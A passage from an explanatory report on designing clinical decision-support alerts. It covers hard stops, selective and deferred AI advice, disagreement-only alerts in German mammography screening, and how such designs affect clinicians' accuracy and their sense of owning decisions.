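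The physician had signed that order and was responsible for it, but seems not to have fully decided on it. A pre-ticked box may therefore weaken ownership more than a pop-up that requires a reason, though it is much less annoying.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians don't simply enter whatever will get them past an alert. In the Philadelphia trial, anyone could have avoided calling the pharmacy by entering the pneumonia reason, but clinicians used it for only seven of the 194 alerts. Some hospitals make overriding harder in other ways, such as requiring a password. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied one such system at a Japanese hospital in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. A password slows the physician down but, unlike a reason, doesn't record why she overrode the alert.

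No researchers seem to have run a trial comparing the same alert with and without a required reason and then asked clinicians how they had reached their decision. A free-text box might prompt more thought than a menu, or clinicians might just type entries such as "ok" and "noted".

### Responsibility with six options, or one

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested directly whether restricting people's choices makes them feel less responsible. They analysed results from 274 participants recruited online; no drone experience was required. Each participant watched ten short videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each video, the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action.

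The screen always displayed six actions. Depending on their group, participants could select all six, or only four, two or one because a simulated AI had greyed out the rest as unsafe. They could also reject every action. In the first nine videos, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience a failure. Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

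| Measure | One option compared with two, four or six | Two, four and six compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility for the crash | Lower | No significant difference |
| Correct decisions in the first nine videos | More | No significant difference |
| Decision time | Shorter | No significant difference |

The fall in responsibility was large. The published statistics imply that the number of options explains about a third of the variation in participants' rank-ordered ratings. Participants with only one option also felt they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about why it happened.

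The similarity between the other three groups is less certain, because with about 68 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation. Even so, people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

Participants with one option did not clearly assign more responsibility to anyone else. They rated the developer's responsibility about the same as the other groups did. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility, since its abstract reports no change but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Some of the responsibility may have disappeared rather than shifted to someone else.

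Participants could refuse but rarely did. Those with one option rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions, slightly more often than the other groups. Faas and colleagues call refusal a pseudo-choice because it would not have saved the drone.

The options in the final video were pseudo-choices, because no action could have prevented the crash. Participants with two or more options still felt responsible, presumably because they thought another choice would have worked. Only those with one option could see that they couldn't have prevented it. Designers could therefore make people feel responsible by giving them options that don't affect the outcome, which Faas and colleagues warn against. This risk is another reason not to treat felt responsibility as proof that someone made the decision.

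The experiment suggests that a hard stop on one dangerous order won't make a physician feel much less responsible if she still has good alternatives. A physician who can't prescribe one antibiotic with warfarin may be able to choose another, so she is closer to the participants with four options than to those with one. But if only that antibiotic will work, the hard stop leaves her no real choice, and she may feel that any harm from the delay is the hospital's fault.

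This evidence is indirect because the participants were lay people in a simulation where no one could get hurt. They answered a single question about a crash they could not have prevented, whereas a physician can often act on a blocked order, for example by phoning a pharmacist. Her professional duty might also keep her ratings high even when the software leaves her only one option.

Hospitals could also offer alternatives within the alert. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making* describes an experiment in which 402 American primary care physicians responded to common clinical scenarios. When the software suggested two or more suitable alternatives to the usual treatment, 62% of physicians chose an alternative, compared with 44% when it suggested only one. This is encouraging, although part of the difference may be because a longer list is more likely to include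 something a physician likes.

### Physicians who object to being blocked

Van Cauwenberge and colleagues interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital about imaginary decision support systems. One said, "I do not think the computer system should be allowed to block you," and added, "I always want to do what I want." Another did not want the system "to order me around". These two physicians were defending their control over the decision rather than predicting that the system would be wrong.

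Others saw some value in being blocked. One thought it could protect "cowboys, people who think they know it best". Another thought it dangerous that physicians could close a pop-up without changing anything. Several preferred a compromise in which they could overrule the system only if they gave a reason. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues conclude that the physicians wanted only a very limited form of control and cared more about feeling in charge than about being in charge.

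The physicians had little experience of such systems, so their views might change after a month of typing reasons. The clinicians in Boston, who dealt with alerts every day, similarly thought an alert should block or interrupt them only as much as the danger justified. "If it's a higher safety risk, then I'm fine with it," one said of prominent alerts that demand a response. They objected most to false alarms, such as warnings about allergies to drugs that a patient had recently taken without trouble.

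Some of the people who managed the alerts blamed a lack of trust. One was frustrated by a feeling among colleagues that "we don't trust the [end-user] to do the right thing". If clinicians also sense this distrust, a hard stop might weaken ownership in a way the drone experiment couldn't detect, because its participants had no professional standing to lose. Only 22 people took part in the Boston interviews, and most of those the researchers contacted never replied, so the participants may have had unusually strong opinions.

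### When a hard stop is worth it

A hard stop has to be better than a pop-up, not just better than no warning. Compared with a pop-up, it prevents the wrong orders that clinicians would still have placed after seeing the warning, but it also delays orders that were right. It is therefore worthwhile when:

wrong orders prevented × harm of each > right orders delayed × harm of each delay

Strom told HCPLive, for *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", when there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. If there were 100 such orders, perhaps 99 would be mistakes, and a pop-up would catch 94 of them. A hard stop would also catch the other five, each of which could seriously harm a baby, but it would delay acne treatment for one woman whose record wrongly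 listed her as pregnant.

In a hypothetical set of 100 orders that would combine warfarin with the antibiotic, 20 patients urgently need both drugs, and clinicians would place 40 of the other 80 orders despite a pop-up. If one in 20 of those 40 patients would have a serious bleed, a hard stop would prevent two bleeds and delay treatment for the 20 patients who urgently need it. A hard stop can therefore be sensible or dangerous, depending on how many serious bleeds it prevents and how many urgent treatments it delays.

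A hard stop is most justified when the error is grave and the software can detect it with almost no false alarms. It also helps if the error is rare, because physicians won't get into the habit of working around a block they seldom see. In such cases a hard stop takes little away from the physician's ownership of her work, since she would almost never have wanted to place the order.

Predictions from a statistical model are rarely certain enough to justify a hard stop. If the sepsis alert prevented physicians from sending patients home, 98 of the 114 patients it kept in hospital would not have sepsis. Even at the 60% risk predicted for the man with pneumonia, software that blocked physicians from keeping such patients on the ward would force an unnecessary transfer to intensive care for about 40 of every 100.

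## Advice shown only when the model is uncertain or disagrees

A hospital can reduce alerts by showing advice only in some cases, such as when the model is confident or when it disagrees with the professional. This *selective advice* leaves most decisions to professionals, and in a large German screening programme it helped radiologists find cancers they had missed. But professionals draw conclusions from the absence of advice, and those conclusions can be wrong. The main studies did not measure ownership, so any claim about how selective advice affects it is an inference.

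### Three rules for when advice appears

| Rule | What the system must know | What the professional sees |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence: show advice only when the model is confident | How likely its own output is to be right | Advice on some cases, nothing on the rest |
| Deferral: hand over the case when the model is unreliable | Where the professional is likely to do better than the model | A message that the case is hers to judge |
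| Disagreement: show advice only when it conflicts with the professional's answer | The answer she has recorded | An alert if the two differ, otherwise nothing |

Suppose the model gives the man with pneumonia a 60% risk of needing intensive care. Under the confidence rule, his physician would probably see nothing, because 60% is close to 50%, where the model is least certain. Under the deferral rule, she would see a message that the decision is left to her. Under the disagreement rule, she would first record her own decision, and an alert that the model classifies him as high-risk would appear only if she chose the ward rather than intensive care.

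The confidence and deferral rules can conflict. A confidence rule hides an unsure model's advice, even when that advice could have helped a professional who is less accurate than the model. A good deferral rule also takes her accuracy into account.

In *learning to defer*, a model is trained either to make a prediction or to pass the case to an expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2018. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), by Mozannar and Sontag, describes a model that adapts to the expert. It can concentrate on the cases she tends to get wrong and leave her those where she has information it lacks, but it has to recognise the latter without seeing that information. In the strict form of this approach, the model decides the cases it keeps without any human, so it no longer gives advice.

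Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a simple version for wildlife photographs from the Serengeti. The model gives each photograph a score from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal), and passes it to a person when:

lower limit ≤ score ≤ upper limit

The researchers chose the limits that gave the highest combined accuracy while keeping the number of photographs sent to people low. Under these limits, people would see about 1% of the photographs. The model was right on 57.7% of those and 97.8% of the rest. The photographs sent to people would therefore be unusually hard, at least for the model.

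### What the absence of an alert implies

When advice appears only if the model disagrees, a professional who sees no alert knows that the model agrees with her. Suppose a clinician answers a yes-or-no question on 1,000 cases with 85% accuracy, and the model is 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, the model will be right on 90% of the 850 cases she gets right and 90% of the 150 she gets wrong.

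| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 765 | 85 |
| Clinician wrong | 135 | 15 |

With only two possible answers, the clinician and the model agree when both are right or both are wrong. That happens in 780 cases, and she is right in 765 of them:

765 / (765 + 15) = 98%

An alert appears in the other 220 cases, and she is right in 85 of them:

85 / (85 + 135) = 39%

Her confidence should therefore rise from 85% to 98% when she sees no alert, and fall to 39% when she sees one. If she changed her answer after every alert, she would always give the model's answer and match its 90% accuracy. To do better than the model, she has to recognise some of the 85 alerts that are wrong.

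These figures assume that her errors and the model's are independent. But a faint shadow on a scan may mislead both. Suppose both are wrong on the same 80 cases, with their overall accuracy unchanged. She alone is then wrong on 70 cases, the model alone on 20, and both are right on 830. Without an alert, she is right 91% of the time (830 / 910). If she assumes 98%, she will expect about 18 errors in those 910 cases instead of the actual 80. Alerts deserve more attention than before, because she is right in only 22% of the cases that trigger one (20 / 90).

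People are more likely to be wrong on cases that the model also gets wrong. In the wildlife experiment, participants who had not seen the model's predictions were right on 66.3% of the photographs it classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for ten datasets covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. These imply that unaided people were right in about 69% of cases and the AI in 77%, and that both were wrong in 10%, compared with the 7% expected if their errors were independent. If an alert had appeared at every disagreement, people would have been right in about 85% of the cases without one. That is better than 69%, but people would still have had reason to check their decisions when no alert appeared.

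At Penda Health, a clinic network in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult uses a language model to read clinicians' notes as they work. It opens a pop-up for a serious concern (red), offers optional advice for a moderate one (yellow) and otherwise shows a green tick. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) shows that a green tick did not mean the treatment was right. Independent physicians graded a sample of visits and found a clinically meaningful treatment error in 34% of those where the tool's last response on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The graders often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain.

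The tick was added because an early version of the tool displayed nothing when it found no problems, and clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. The tick solved that problem by signalling approval instead. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinician, Njeri, welcomed the tool's feedback, which to her included "you're on the right track".

### Telling clinicians that the model has deferred

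Researchers who simulate deferral usually assume that a professional who gets no prediction will decide as she would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which could occur in any combination.

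Every clinician first judged three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's score for all three conditions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the scores most likely to do harm with the message "the model defers to you". They knew the right diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong score, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers only the conditions whose scores they had marked for hiding.

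| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Not treated despite needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Mostly wrong scores | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians seem to have taken the message as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the scores still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. If a physician sees a high score for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily.

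Overall accuracy under deferral did not differ significantly from accuracy without AI. The researchers compared each group only with the cases without AI, so it is also uncertain whether hiding the scores was better than showing them. The rise in missed treatment was statistically significant, which matters because delaying antibiotics can be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary course. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, but by only 2 among those who had. Experience may teach people what a deferral means, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate these factors.

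The results were more encouraging in the wildlife experiment, in which 198 lay participants judged 80 photographs that the model had deferred to humans. They were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred, and 58.4% when told nothing. Bondi and colleagues think the message led participants to expect a hard photograph and concentrate more. Adding the model's prediction made participants less accurate, mainly because it misled them when it was wrong.

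In that experiment, each photograph involved only one question, so a deferral could not make one answer look more likely than another. But the clinicians saw a deferral on one condition beside scores for others. If a hospital wants to hide some of a model's output for a patient, it might do better to hide all of it, although neither experiment compared the two designs.

### Showing advice only when it is worth the interruption

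A disagreement rule can still produce too many alerts. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose showing advice only when its expected benefit exceeds the cost of making the expert reconsider. Their system needs the expert's first answer, her confidence in it and a record of how she has responded to advice before. From these it estimates how likely she is to accept a given piece of advice. For advice that contradicts her:

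expected loss = chance she accepts × loss from the AI's answer + chance she refuses × loss from her own answer + cost of the disagreement

In symbols:

L = p · V(y, ŷ) + (1 − p) · V(y, h) + α

Here *p* is the chance that she accepts the advice, *y* is the right answer, *ŷ* is the AI's answer and *h* is hers. V is the loss from a final decision, which is zero if the decision is right, and α is the added loss from the time and effort that the disagreement takes. Without advice, the loss is V(y, h). Because the right answer is unknown, the system averages the loss over the possible right answers and shows the advice only if doing so lowers the expected loss.

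The rule becomes simpler when there are two possible answers and every error costs 1. If the AI's advice has a probability *q* of being right, accepting it corrects an error with probability *q* and causes one with probability 1 − *q*, for a net gain of 2*q* − 1. The advice is worth showing when:

p × (2q − 1) > α

Suppose ten disagreements are as bad as one wrong decision, so α is 0.1, and the advice is 80% likely to be right. If the physician has a 40% chance of accepting it, the expected gain is 0.24, which is above α, so the system shows the advice. If she has a 10% chance, the gain is 0.06, which is below α, so the system withholds it. For the clinician with 85% accuracy and independent errors, alerts are right 61% of the time, so they are worth showing only if she accepts more than about 44% of them.

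Wolczynski and colleagues tested their method on data about heart disease, loan applications and employees leaving their jobs. They simulated experts whose strengths, weaknesses and responses to advice were based on earlier research. The usual approach, an AI trained for accuracy that comments on every case, often left the simulated experts worse off than if they had received no advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. The selective method generally either helped or did no harm, including in some settings where the AI was less accurate than the expert.

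One simulated cardiologist was 90% accurate on men and 60% accurate on women, but 97.5% confident about both. Although most of the patients were men, 65% of the selective system's advice was about women. The cardiologist was nearly twice as likely to accept the selective system's advice on women as the ordinary system's, because the selective system had learned to give advice with higher confidence scores.

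In another simulation, a missed case of heart disease counted three times as much as a false alarm, and there was no penalty for disagreeing with the expert. The selective system corrected 70% of the expert's missed cases, compared with 26% for the ordinary one. But when it contradicted the expert, it was right only 35% of the time, and she made 18% more errors in total than she would have alone. Accepting more errors to miss fewer cases is reasonable if the weighting is correct, but a doctor who didn't know about the weighting might conclude that the system was bad.

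These results show that the method works when real experts resemble the simulated ones. The simulated experts accepted or refused advice based on their own confidence and the AI's, the same two things the system uses to predict their choices. When the researchers made those predictions less accurate, the benefits shrank, but the system still avoided most of the harm.

If alerts appear whenever the model disagrees, a physician who sees no alert knows that the model agrees with her. This method may also withhold an alert because she is predicted to reject it, so a stubborn physician would hear about fewer of her possible errors than an open-minded one. If she takes the missing alert as agreement, she may become surer of the judgments she is least willing to reconsider.

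### A second look at mammograms in Germany

The largest test of a disagreement rule in real work is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the German programme, and a conference discusses the scan if either finds it suspicious. In PRAIM, at least one radiologist used software with AI for 260,739 women. The radiologist read the scan first. If she called it unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the area and prompted her to look again. She could accept or reject the suggestion.

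| Step | Number of scans | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of all scans |
| Alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48% |
| Clinic recalled the woman for more tests | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 | 38% |

The safety-net alert appeared for fewer than one scan in 100, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, which compares well with drug warnings that clinicians override out of habit. The radiologists also took the alerts seriously, spending a median of 99 seconds on scans with an alert, compared with 30 seconds on scans for which the AI made no confident prediction.

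The second radiologist might have sent some of these scans to the conference anyway, so Eisemann and colleagues may slightly overstate the effect when they write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. The safety net's 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, which fits the overall result. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Clinics recalled about the same share of women in both groups. Radiologists chose when to use the AI software, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers corrected for those choices. It is too early to say how many of the extra cancers would ever have harmed the women.

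The software used a confidence rule as well. It tagged 59% of scans as "normal" in the worklist before radiologists opened them, and most of the rest had neither a tag nor an alert. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged scans (about 1 in 7,700) and 1,659 among the 105,848 untagged ones (about 1 in 64), so a missing tag indicated a higher chance of cancer. They may have missed some cancers in tagged scans, which they read faster, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

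Some radiologists read the tagged scans in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the untagged ones, partly because it had better tools for studying suspicious images. Switching turned off the safety net for the scans most likely to need it. The radiologists took a missing tag as a sign that the scan needed more careful work, whereas the designers had presumably thought of an untagged scan as one without advice.

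Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, describe a different use of disagreement, in which the AI flags some scans for further human review after two radiologists have read them. The extra review also found additional cancers. The difference for ownership is that the person who reconsiders a scan may not be one of the two who first read it.

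### Independent judgments and a second person

Berger and colleagues studied this kind of arrangement more generally. In their *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers compared this with ordinary AI advice, using more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Four of the ten datasets came from dermatologists and endoscopists, and the rest came from lay people.

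The confirmation tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. The difference came from the one-third of cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who received AI advice was finally right | Second person was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The second person had no answer to defend and sided with the AI much more often. This was an advantage because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but when it was wrong, the confirmation tree was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, partly because cases that misled the AI often misled the second person too.

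This only approximates a comparison between advice-first and independent work, because in several of the datasets people had answered alone before they saw the advice. Some of their reluctance to change may therefore come from commitment to a first answer. The researchers also simulated the confirmation tree by pairing people's unaided answers, whereas a real second reader would know that she receives only disputed cases.

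The confirmation tree also uses more labour, because it needs a second person in a fifth to a half of cases, while the people who received advice worked alone. Some of the 4.45 points may come from the second person rather than from keeping the judgments independent. A fairer test would give the advised professionals a colleague to consult when they disagree with the AI.

### Owning the decision and the disagreement

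Under the disagreement rule, professionals form their own judgment in every case and see no advice on most of them. In the example with 1,000 cases, the physician sees none on 780. She reached those decisions for her own reasons, so she probably owns them as fully as she would without AI, unless she starts to rely on the alerts. A radiologist who expects the software to catch her mistakes may read less carefully. She would still record the first judgment, but she would have weaker reasons for it.

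Deferral probably has a more mixed effect. A message that leaves the patient to the physician makes clear that the decision is hers. But deferral also gives her the cases on which the model is least reliable, and she may feel that she is there to take the blame. Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred. Under strict deferral, the system decides the remaining cases without her, so a hospital could not reasonably expect her to own those decisions.

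In a confirmation tree, the first professional owns her judgment, but whenever the AI disagrees with it, a second professional who may never meet the patient makes the final decision. This might improve a hospital's accuracy but leave neither professional feeling that the decision is entirely her own.

An alert shown only when the model disagrees suggests that the professional has made a mistake, and refusing it leaves a record. The radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts. If a woman whose alert was rejected later develops cancer, the software's log could be evidence that the radiologist saw a warning and dismissed it. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit might therefore accept a doubtful alert, basing the decision on legal risk rather than on the scan.

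Employers can use such records too. Penda tracked how often each clinician's visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. It also coached them and made the tool faster. The share of visits that ended this way fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at about 40% among colleagues whose alerts the software logged but did not display. Clinicians with the tool also made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those colleagues. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that a later randomised trial again found better decisions, but no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes.

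It is unclear how many clinicians changed a decision because they found the alert convincing and how many because they wanted a better ranking. Penda's survey covered quality of care and satisfaction, but not ownership of decisions. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some problems before any alert appeared. They may have become better at treating patients, or at writing notes that don't trigger alerts.

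A record of disagreement can also support the professional. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow up the rejected alerts over two to three years, which should show how many of the women developed cancer. If few did, the radiologists will have evidence that their rejections spared women unnecessary tests. A hospital that logs only the rejections that went wrong would not have this evidence, and its staff would have good reason to stop disagreeing with the alerts.
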